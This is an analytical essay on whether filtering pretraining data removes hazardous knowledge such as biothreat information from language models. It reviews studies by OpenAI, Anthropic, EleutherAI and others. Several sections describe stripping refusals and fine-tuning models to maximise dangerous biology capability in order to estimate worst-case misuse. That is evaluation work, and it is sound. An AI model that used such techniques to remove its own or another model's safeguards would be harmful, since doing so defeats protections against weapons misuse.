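O'Brien and colleagues summarise the views of several researchers who argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that it truly lacks an ability. Prompts, changes to activations and fine-tuning work in different ways, so one may expose knowledge that another misses. If all of them fail to elicit the knowledge, its absence becomes a better explanation than its suppression.

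Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this to testing a building under loads greater than it will ever carry. In 64 of the 65 unlearned models they studied, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt-based method. It did so in 60 of the 65 when compared with methods that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. A model that withstands fine-tuning is therefore likely to withstand prompts too, although all 65 models came from the same original.

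The study also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well eleven methods worked. Several methods may therefore fail for the same reason, so their failures may not be separate evidence.

The main reply is that any set of tests gives only a lower bound on what someone could get out of a model. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) makes this argument about malicious users, who can keep trying new prompts after evaluators stop. Further effort might uncover more risk, so the true level could be higher than the evaluators found. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this applies to their own results.

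Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) proved in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that a limited number of tests cannot, in general, guarantee that a model follows a rule in every case, because all the exceptions may be among the untested cases. Evaluators can, however, estimate average performance from a random sample. An auditor could therefore estimate how a filtered model would do on more questions like those in WMDP-Bio, but could not establish in this way that no question would draw out the missing knowledge. The proof applies to evaluators who see only a model's responses, not to those who inspect or alter the model.

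Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so failed attempts can't prove that knowledge is absent, but they can still be good evidence. In the invented example, one failure on the better test raised the probability of absence from 50% to 90%. The harder problem is that nobody can measure how often today's tests miss knowledge that methods invented later will find. *Safety Cases* recommends leaving a margin for this by showing that a model also fails at easier versions of a dangerous task. Chance-level performance on harmless questions about a subject is more reassuring than failure on only the hardest questions.

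The margin a developer needs depends on who might try to extract the knowledge. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for human misuse, evaluators need to find only what people could extract from the model, which may be less than its full potential. A company that keeps its weights private can give evaluators advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune. Publishing the weights removes most of these advantages and lets outsiders keep trying for as long as they like.

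## How OpenAI and Anthropic measured their own filters

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to measure how filtering affected their own models. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with about 117 billion parameters. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Its researchers then removed the refusals from a copy and compared the copy's performance in biology with that of another OpenAI model. Two weeks after the release, Anthropic described an experiment in which it pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

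### Two changes to the biology data

OpenAI reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data in two ways. It reused its filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the company also *downsampled* several biology datasets, cutting them by about half.

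Downsampling makes a subject rarer, so the model may learn it less well, but it is a poor way to keep a model from learning facts that many documents repeat. If a thousand documents mention that Titan orbits Saturn and the developer drops half of them at random, about 500 remain, which is plenty to learn from. Even a fact that appears in only ten documents has about one chance in a thousand of disappearing completely. A filter that recognised every passage about Saturn, however, would remove all thousand of the Titan documents.

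### What a score of zero meant

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to estimate the worst that someone could do with the published weights. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Afterward, it refused almost no unsafe requests and performed about as well as before on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained it to do as well as possible on biology, with access to a web browser.

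Removing the refusals mattered most on a test of long written answers about biological threats that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Human experts score roughly 20% on it, and the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After both steps of training, the model scored higher than the experts. Without that result, the 0.0 could have been mistaken for evidence that OpenAI's data filter had removed the knowledge. OpenAI's model card also reports that all the versions without refusals seemed able to put together relevant information for every stage the test covers.

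Refusal removal corrected a badly misleading score. The corrected score still doesn't show what the model learned in pretraining, because gpt-oss could search the web in the model card's results for this test. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals. The model might have found a page that the filter had removed from its training data, so an auditor testing the filter would want the score without browsing.

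The released model rarely refused on the other three biology tests in the paper, which ask about laboratory work without any openly harmful purpose, so there was little for refusal removal to correct. Even after extra training on finding errors in laboratory protocols, the model was still worse at it than human experts.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, every model also scored 0% in simulated computer networks unless it had hints. The original gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so its zero reflected an inability to finish the task. That isn't good evidence that it lacked knowledge about hacking, because Wallace and colleagues attributed most of its cybersecurity failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

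### Refusal or inability

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check its fine-tuning methods. One reviewer, the independent AI evaluator METR, made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. One of those six was that OpenAI share refusal rates from before and after the fine-tuning, and specify which failures came from refusal and which from a lack of capability.

OpenAI says it adopted this recommendation, separating refusals from other failures and reporting the rates before and after. METR counted it as implemented, citing several graphs that include a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed. Such graphs can show how much of a change came from compliance alone and how much came from the later biology training.

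An audit of a filter would need to divide the failures further, because a "lack of capability" could mean either that the model never learned a fact or that it can't use what it learned.

OpenAI rejected the reviewers' related proposal for a combined score that would account for refusals by closed models, saying that these models already answered the harmless stand-in questions, except on the Gryphon test. That fits the results for gpt-oss, where refusals distorted one biology test badly and the others very little.

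METR reviewed only how OpenAI tested for misuse after fine-tuning, not the model as a whole, and OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the approval process did not change its conclusions. Its positive verdict on the refusal data is useful evidence that OpenAI addressed that problem, but METR did not check whether the filter had worked.

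### The comparison with o4-mini

To test whether reducing the biology data had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The two scored similarly on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had not downsampled o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology.

OpenAI first gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss, which made the two models' scores easier to compare. Without this step, one model might have scored lower because it refused more questions, and the gap would have looked like a difference in knowledge.

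Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss's biology performance was "not off trend", meaning about as good as its general ability would predict. They concluded that the downsampling had no substantial effect.

That conclusion is plausible, given how much biology remains after a developer removes half of it. The researchers also suggest that continuing to pretrain gpt-oss on biology text might not bring quick gains, but they say elsewhere that restoring the documents removed by the CBRN filter might improve the model further. Both statements can be true, because more ordinary biology may add little to a model already trained on a great deal of it, while the filtered documents may contain facts missing from its training data. Wallace and colleagues report no experiment that put those documents back.

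### Why the comparison cannot isolate the filter

Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's training data also went through the CBRN filters. OpenAI had built the filters for an earlier model, so it may well have used them for o4-mini too. If it did, both models lacked the same documents, and comparing them could not have revealed the filters' effect. If it did not, the comparison tested the filters and the downsampling together, and the result would be some evidence against a large effect from either. The paper presents the finding as one about "pre-training filtering", but the only difference in biology data it describes is the downsampling.

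Other differences between the models could also have hidden an effect of filtering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without filtering gpt-oss would have scored five points above o4-mini in biology, because its training text concentrated on science and technology. If filtering lowered its score by five points, the two models would score the same, and the filter would appear to have done nothing. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to train a second gpt-oss in the same way on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their much smaller models.

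gpt-oss recalled fewer facts than o4-mini. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss answered 16.8% correctly without browsing and o4-mini 23.4%. On a test of facts about people, they scored 29.8% and 35.6%. OpenAI expected this, since smaller models tend to know less about the world.

It is therefore a little surprising that gpt-oss kept up in biology. The biology tests may depend more on reasoning than on recall, so a model could lack a fair number of facts and still do well. If so, they would be a poor way to detect a filter meant to remove facts.

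The tests may also have covered material that the filter never touched. For TroubleshootingBench, a test introduced in the paper, scientists wrote up 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that could not be found online, so a filter applied to web text could hardly have removed them. In another test, models have to fix errors in commonly published protocols, which a filter aimed at weapons should leave in place. Good scores on both tests would be what OpenAI hoped for from a precise filter.

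### Greenblatt's doubt and O'Brien's reply

When the gpt-oss results came out, Ryan Greenblatt, the lead researcher on the password-locked models, guessed that the filter had done very little. The model seemed close to o4-mini and o3, a stronger OpenAI model, and Greenblatt saw no biology task on which it did much worse. Greenblatt thought an effective filter would have removed enough virology text to sharply lower scores on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and there was no sign of this. Greenblatt still put the chance that the filter had a big effect at around 40%.

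O'Brien replied that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to draw strong conclusions. The company had not said how much effort it put into the filter, how much text it removed or how sophisticated the method was. O'Brien was glad OpenAI had acknowledged filtering at all, but thought a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets.

The virology argument depends on what OpenAI meant the filter to remove. If it targeted virology broadly, an unchanged score suggests that the filter missed much of the text or that the model worked out the answers from what remained. If it targeted only passages about weapons, even a perfect filter might not change the score. A description of the filter's scope would help decide between these readings. Without one, Greenblatt's doubt is reasonable, but O'Brien's caution is harder to dispute because a narrow filter that worked could produce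 the same scores as a filter that failed.

### Anthropic's paired models

Anthropic's experiment avoided most of these problems. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining dataset for harmful CBRN content. They removed the documents that scored above a chosen threshold, pretrained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared it with one pretrained on the unfiltered data.

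Chen and colleagues drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. If they had only deleted documents, the filtered model would have trained on less text than the other model and might have done worse for that reason alone. They describe no refusal training for either model, so there were no refusals to remove before testing.

They measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the collection that includes WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. On tests of general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, prose and code, they found no significant drop at the threshold they chose.

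### How 2.9 points became a third

Chen and colleagues describe the fall from 33.7% to 30.8% as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing. The full score fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of its original value.

The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8. The share that survived filtering is therefore:

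(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

About two-thirds of the above-chance performance remained. The last row of the table converts the scores into the number of questions a model answered correctly without guessing, on the simple assumption that it picked one of the four options at random for the rest.

| Measure | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
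| Accuracy | 33.7% | 30.8% | 9% |
| Points above chance | 8.7 | 5.8 | 33% |
| Answers known, if all others are random guesses | 11.6% | 7.7% | 33% |

On that assumption, the unfiltered model answered about 12 of every 100 questions correctly without guessing, and the filtered model about 8. Subtracting chance is the right way to compare them because no filter can stop a model from guessing. But it also makes a small absolute change look large, because neither model scored far above chance.

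It also makes the result less precise. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If both true scores lay at the ends of those margins, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

The 25% baseline is uncertain because the answer options can contain cues to the right answer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points came from such cues and that filtering didn't affect them. Real knowledge would then account for 5.7 points, and a loss of 2.9 would be about half of that. The filter may have removed a larger share of the knowledge than the headline figure suggests. Some of the 2.9 points may also reflect a change in how well the model exploited cues.

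The filtered model still scored clearly above chance, so the experiment shows a partial reduction in performance on the test, not a complete lack of knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues left it to future work to test how much of the lost performance fine-tuning or suitable material in the prompt could restore.

An outsider without access to the unfiltered model would have struggled to detect an effect of this size. If Anthropic had trained the filtered model to refuse and published only that model, an auditor who removed the refusals and measured 30.8% could not have told whether an unfiltered version would have scored 33.7% or 60%. Removing the refusals could also have shifted the score by a point or two, as abliteration did on MMLU for some models, and that is a large error when the effect is only 2.9 points.

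### An accurate classifier can make a poor filter

Developers sometimes judge a filter by how well its classifier recognises harmful text, a measure that Anthropic's experiment gives a reason to distrust. Chen and colleagues had no real documents with reliable labels, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write answers to harmful questions and to ordinary science questions. They compared several classifiers on these answers, using a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed harmful documents and false alarms.

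Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model the researchers fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. The larger model was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they scanned everything with the small model and tried adding the larger one as a second step.

The model pretrained on the two-step filter's output did slightly better on the harmful questions than the model pretrained on unfiltered data, even though the two-step filter should have worked at least as well as the small classifier alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the artificial examples, and that written instructions may capture what makes a document harmful less well than labelled examples do. They chose to use the small classifier alone.

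A filter could remove no measurable knowledge even if its classifier was 96% accurate on a test set, because that accuracy only shows how well the classifier sorts documents like the ones in the set. The developer has to test the model to learn what knowledge it lacks.

### How far a narrow filter can go

A narrow filter may well have only a modest effect on a large model, because much of what someone would need to know about dangerous biology also appears in ordinary microbiology, which the filter keeps. Removing that too would make the model much less useful to scientists. The model may also make up for some of what is missing by searching the web or reasoning from related facts.

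O'Brien thinks the public evidence is too thin to settle the matter, and has listed questions that an account of filtering at a large company should answer, including how the loss of dangerous knowledge compared with any loss in related subjects, whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, and whether the developer replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on similar topics. O'Brien also wants to know whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts.

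Anthropic's account of its 2025 experiment answers many of these questions, but OpenAI's account of gpt-oss answers almost none. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic report losses on neighbouring science, compare several filters and explain how they kept the number of examples equal. However, their tests of harmful knowledge were textbook-like, and they say only that the model was medium-sized.

Results from small models, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*, may not carry over to large ones. O'Brien said in early 2026 that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with model size, but lacked the computing power. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could run that experiment more easily.

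### Statements about newer models

Both companies have since described the data behind particular models in more general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, published in 2026, describes "rigorous filtering" as part of the company's data processing. Outsiders can't test that description because it doesn't specify a reference model or a change in score.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the newer model's better alignment partly to changes in the composition of its pretraining data. Better alignment is not evidence that filtering removed hazardous knowledge, because a model can behave better than its predecessor and still have all the same knowledge.

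Anthropic's September 2026 public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes the model as pretrained on "large, diverse datasets", which could be true with almost any filter or none. Moonshot's paired scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro are much more informative, although they concern hacking, not biology.

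## What models trained on filtered data know, recognise and refuse

Two research projects trained matched models on filtered and unfiltered data, and described them in far more detail than OpenAI gave for gpt-oss. *Deep Ignorance* removed text related to biological threats. The other project removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and then trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. Some of those models learned to refuse questions they could not have answered.

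### Building the matched models

O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from 15,231 papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted the scientific terms from each paper and then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology and kept those with at least 40% of their appearances in the threat-related papers. The remaining 6,178 terms still included broad ones such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

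The strict filter, which used the list alone, removed roughly 35 million documents (8.42%) from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% of documents from the final stage. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

All the models had the same architecture and trained on the same number of tokens. To reach that number, the filtered models repeated a little of the text that remained after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio. This left it weaker than other open models of its size, but it knew enough for a loss of knowledge from filtering to be detectable.

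Even the most thorough filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The pretraining runs came under a computing contract worth $476,000. That expense helps explain why outsiders rarely build a reference model for someone else's release, even when they could get the data.

### What the filters took away

O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of filters. The table gives the results before anyone tampered with the models. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The average covers MMLU, LAMBADA and two common-sense tests.

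| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | WMDP-Bio cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

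All four filtered models scored within two points of chance on the cloze test, so a developer may not need the bluntest filter.

The filtered models kept their general ability. Three of them had a higher average score than the unfiltered model, but this is weak evidence that filtering helps. Most of the largest gain comes from LAMBADA, and LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers trained two finished models further on multiple-choice questions. Scores on this test therefore seem to change for reasons unrelated to biology. The strict filter may have caused a small real loss on MMLU, where the score fell by 1.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

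For comparison, they took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted subject. Before any tampering, the edited models scored much like the filtered ones, slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the cloze test. As in the Saturn example, an auditor could not tell from the scores alone which model had never learned the subject.

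### No refusals to remove

The *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained to refuse requests. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the usual instruction tuning because they only needed the models to answer single questions, not to chat fluently. The models had already learned the question-and-answer format, since nearly a fifth of the text in the final training stage was instructions, questions and answers.

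The low scores are easier to interpret because the models did not refuse, so no one had to remove refusals by a method that might have damaged recall. The models with different cloze scores also differ, as far as the researchers could manage, only in their training data.

*Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering can produce a model that lacks the filtered knowledge, but it doesn't test whether an auditor could recognise such a model after someone had trained it to refuse. A released chat model has usually gone through instruction tuning, refusal training and perhaps other changes, so an auditor who removes its refusals gets a model that only resembles the one that existed before those changes.

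### Removing medicine token by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They chose medicine because models this small have so little dangerous ability that its loss couldn't be measured. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and disease, but excluded public health, psychology and non-medical genetics.

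Filtering tokens is useful because knowledge often appears in documents about something else. An article on buying a telescope might mention that Titan is Saturn's largest moon. A document filter must keep or remove the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove just the clause about Titan. Models can learn from many such fragments. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

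Their own data had the same pattern. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical by their finer labels. Document filtering therefore left in fragments of medical text and removed a lot of harmless text.

The researchers tried two versions of token filtering, which had very different effects on refusals. In *masking*, the model still reads the medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical word, so the model never sees it.

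In models with 521 million weights, token filtering could worsen predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did, while harming predictions of biology text less. Token filtering was about ten times less effective when the researchers started masking only after 40% of training.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The most striking number in the study is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model trained with token removal, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The calculation starts with the filtered model's loss on medical articles, meaning how badly it predicts them. The researchers also trained unfiltered models of several sizes, which gave them a curve relating computation to loss. From that curve they could estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

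slowdown = computation used by the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It does not measure how much effort it would take to teach the model medicine afterwards through fine-tuning.

The figure of 7,000 probably relies on extending the curve beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained. They increased the training data in step with model size, so the computation grew roughly with the square of the size, and their 1.8-billion-weight model took about 900 times as much computation as their 61-million-weight one. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the larger model's computation would be smaller than any in that range. The gap between 7,000 and 30 is so wide that this uncertainty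 hardly affects the comparison.

Loss also favours token filtering, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will predict them badly even if it picked up a few medical facts. Rathi and Radford recognised that masking in particular has this problem, and also tested their largest models on questions.

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. *DETER* (2026), which also studies removing medical knowledge, compares models with 521 million and about 1 billion weights and suggests that token filtering may become more important as models grow. It also examines the stronger measure of training the model against medical text instead of skipping it. All these models are small by current standards, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable ones, which might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses.

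### Near-chance scores and confident nonsense

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer multiple-choice questions and then tested them on questions from Indian and American medical exams. The filtered models scored around chance on both. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the American questions and on the medical part of MMLU. Neither method noticeably affected scores in other sciences or the humanities, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

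The researchers also wanted to run these tests on smaller models, but even the unfiltered versions did too badly for the results to be meaningful.

They also trained chat versions and asked them common health questions that people type into search engines. A language model judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. Token filtering reduced correctness much more than relevance or coherence. The paper reports a tenfold drop in correctness in one place and up to twentyfold in another, compared with three- or fourfold for the other two measures. Document filtering had a milder effect.

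The answers show what missing knowledge can look like. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model began with a sore throat and a runny nose. The model trained with token removal said that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat", usually below 10°C, and that Covid is much the same. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the same model recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of the sun. The masked model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

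These answers are more informative than a wrong letter on a multiple-choice test. A model that takes "cold" to mean cold weather in a question about Covid probably has a problem beyond failing to retrieve the right symptom. But an unlearning edit can also produce nonsense, so the researchers' knowledge of what these models were trained on is stronger evidence than the answers.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

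A model with almost no medical knowledge can still recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on each model's activations to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. The probes worked nearly as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones. They did somewhat worse on small models trained with token filtering, but the gap shrank as model size increased.

This seems less strange if a model can recognise a subject without understanding it. Someone who can't read Greek can easily pick out the Greek sentences in an English book. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models do something similar, separating words they were trained on from words they were not.

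To test this idea, they trained probes on their smallest models to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model or the one trained with document filtering, even though probes on the token-filtered models could separate either field from non-medical text.

In an audit, finding a subject represented in a model's activations is therefore poor evidence that the model knows the subject. Earlier studies found that models still recognise harmful requests after their refusals are removed. The medical models show that recognition can also be present when most of the knowledge behind it is missing.

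### Refusing without knowing the answer

A model may only need to recognise a topic to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained the chat versions of their largest models to decline health questions in a single sentence while answering ordinary instructions as usual. They repeated the training three times with different random starting points, then tested the models on questions they had not seen.

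| Pretraining data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Token removal | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Token masking | Slightly below the baseline | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary instructions | Nearly as often as health questions |

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, which knew far more medicine. The filtered model had very little medical knowledge behind its refusals. Before refusal training, the same chat model had answered health questions with remarks about lung cleaning and the lack of heat, and removing the refusals would probably bring back answers of about that quality.

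This model is a real counterpart to the Saturn model whose developer both filtered its training text and trained it to refuse. An auditor would be wrong to infer from its firm refusals that it was withholding knowledge.

Only removal produced the improvement, which fits the explanation about unfamiliar words. After removal, a word like "thrombus" rarely appears in the pretraining data, so it stands out in a question. The word is more familiar to a model trained with masking, which still processes it many times as context.

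The same explanation doesn't explain the result for document filtering as well, which was worse than with no filtering. Perhaps that model was trained on too little medical text to represent the subject clearly, but enough that the words were not unfamiliar. Its activations still separated medical text from other text, so the information was available, but refusal training somehow failed to make good use of it.

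The poor result for document filtering also depended on how the researchers taught refusal. When they trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, document filtering did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model and refused few ordinary instructions. Masking matched the unfiltered model, and removal again did best by a wide margin.

Medicine may also be an easy case because its vocabulary is so distinctive. A filter aimed at a narrow, dangerous part of biology would leave most of the surrounding vocabulary in place, so a model might find it harder to recognise questions that fall in the gap. Even so, one clear case is enough to show that a model can refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know.

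### When removing harmful text backfires

Filtering looks much less effective in studies of general harmfulness. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to rate web text for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then gave the models safety training and fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

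| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same plus example refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly worse. They did better with added text that discussed harmful subjects responsibly or showed someone declining. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without any unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it.

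These figures measure compliance, not the quality of the answers. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on the safest text risks a considerable loss of factual coverage. The model trained that way had the highest compliance rate, but it may have known less about harmful subjects than the unfiltered model. In the medical results, token removal left a model that knew less and refused more, so a change in how often a model refuses is a poor guide to what filtering did to its knowledge.

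O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on two of these models, one filtered and one not. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was considerably easier to get it to comply by putting examples in the prompt. They caution that the models are small.

Similar evidence exists for toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on a cleaned web collection and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so having less of it could not explain any harm. The scores below measure how toxic the models' writing was, from 0 to 100.

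| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the forum-trained model was more toxic than the clean one, but its toxicity was much easier to reduce. Strong steering damages a model's general ability to predict text, so the fairest comparison is between the forum-trained model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. In that comparison, the forum-trained model had both a lower toxicity score (16.3 against 19.8) and a lower loss on general text (2.65 against 2.88).

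Li and colleagues think that exposure to toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. In a toy model, they found that a pattern with few training examples tends to share a direction in activation space with unrelated patterns, so steering against it disturbs them too. More examples separate it from them. In the larger models, probes for toxicity were slightly more accurate on average after training on the forum text, and a few parts of the network became noticeably better at detecting it. The benefit peaked at around 10% forum text and then shrank.

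### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge but not for *propensities* (tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests). A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. But a model can insult someone with words it learned from novels and news reports, and it can agree to a harmful request simply because it has learned to be helpful.

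The results are at least consistent with this. Li and colleagues' clean model, trained on almost no toxic text, still scored 41.4 for toxicity, not far below the 49.5 of the model trained with the forum data. The *Deep Ignorance* models, whose training data was filtered for biological threats, scored near chance on the cloze test.

Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation for the contrast. A model trained without medical text can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a nasty way, so a model trained on little of it cannot recognise it by its vocabulary. This would explain why removing medical tokens made refusal training easier, while removing toxic text made toxicity harder to control.

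If the distinction is right, adding text should be more useful than removing it when a developer wants to change a tendency. The results of Maini and colleagues suggest this, as does *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reports that models tend to behave better when synthetic documents are added to their pretraining data. That approach does not obviously require filtering the rest of the data.

However, researchers proposed this distinction after seeing conflicting results, to explain them. The studies differ in model size, filtering method and what they measured. The knowledge studies tested whether a model could answer correctly, while the studies of tendencies mostly tested how it behaved after further training, steering or prompting. Those differences could account for some of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis, and their tests on the models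 from *Safety Pretraining* support only the half about tendencies.

Filtering does not affect every scientific subject the way it affects a list of facts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that filtering was relatively easy to reverse in the protein models it studied.

Many dangerous abilities also fall somewhere between a fact and a tendency. Finding a software flaw takes some specialised knowledge, but also general skill in programming and reasoning, which no developer would want to filter out. Moonshot's filtered model, for instance, kept most of its hacking ability. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text that contains medical knowledge, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. The more an ability depends on skills a model can learn from ordinary text, the less of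 it this kind of filter is likely to remove.

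## How a model can answer despite the filter

Suppose a developer says it removed all text about Saturn from a model's training data. An auditor then removes the model's refusals, and the model correctly answers that Titan orbits Saturn. The answer alone doesn't show whether the filter failed. The model could have learned the fact from a document the filter missed, but it could also have inferred it from documents the developer had good reason to keep, or taken it from material supplied with the question.

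### Text the filter missed

A filter that misses fewer relevant documents usually removes more harmless ones. *Recall* is the share of relevant documents that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of caught documents that are relevant. A filter that removes everything remotely suspicious has high recall but low precision.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) give the *Deep Ignorance* filter as an example, with only 44% precision at 98% recall. They attribute these figures to the filter's classifier, but O'Brien and colleagues report them for the list of terms they applied before the classifier. The list caught nearly all the relevant documents in their test, but most of what it caught was harmless.

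O'Brien and colleagues cautiously set the classifier to reject any document that scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training. For another model they raised the threshold to 0.5, which removed only 2.02%. A higher threshold keeps more useful science, but the filter also misses more of the text it is meant to remove.

A filter with 98% recall can still miss a lot of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model judge about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and it rated about 11% of them as relevant. If that share held for all 35 million documents that the strict filter removed from the main stage of pretraining, about 4 million of them were relevant. Missing 2% of all relevant documents would then leave roughly 80,000 in the training data.

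The true number could be much higher. Most of the relevant documents in the test were scientific papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The test included only web documents that the list had already flagged, so it could not measure how many relevant web pages the list had missed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled examples came almost entirely from papers, while relevant knowledge could also appear in news articles or lecture transcripts.

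The filtered models still scored near chance on the cloze test, so they learned little of what that test covers from whatever text got through the filter. A larger model might have learned more from the same text.

### How much missed text can teach

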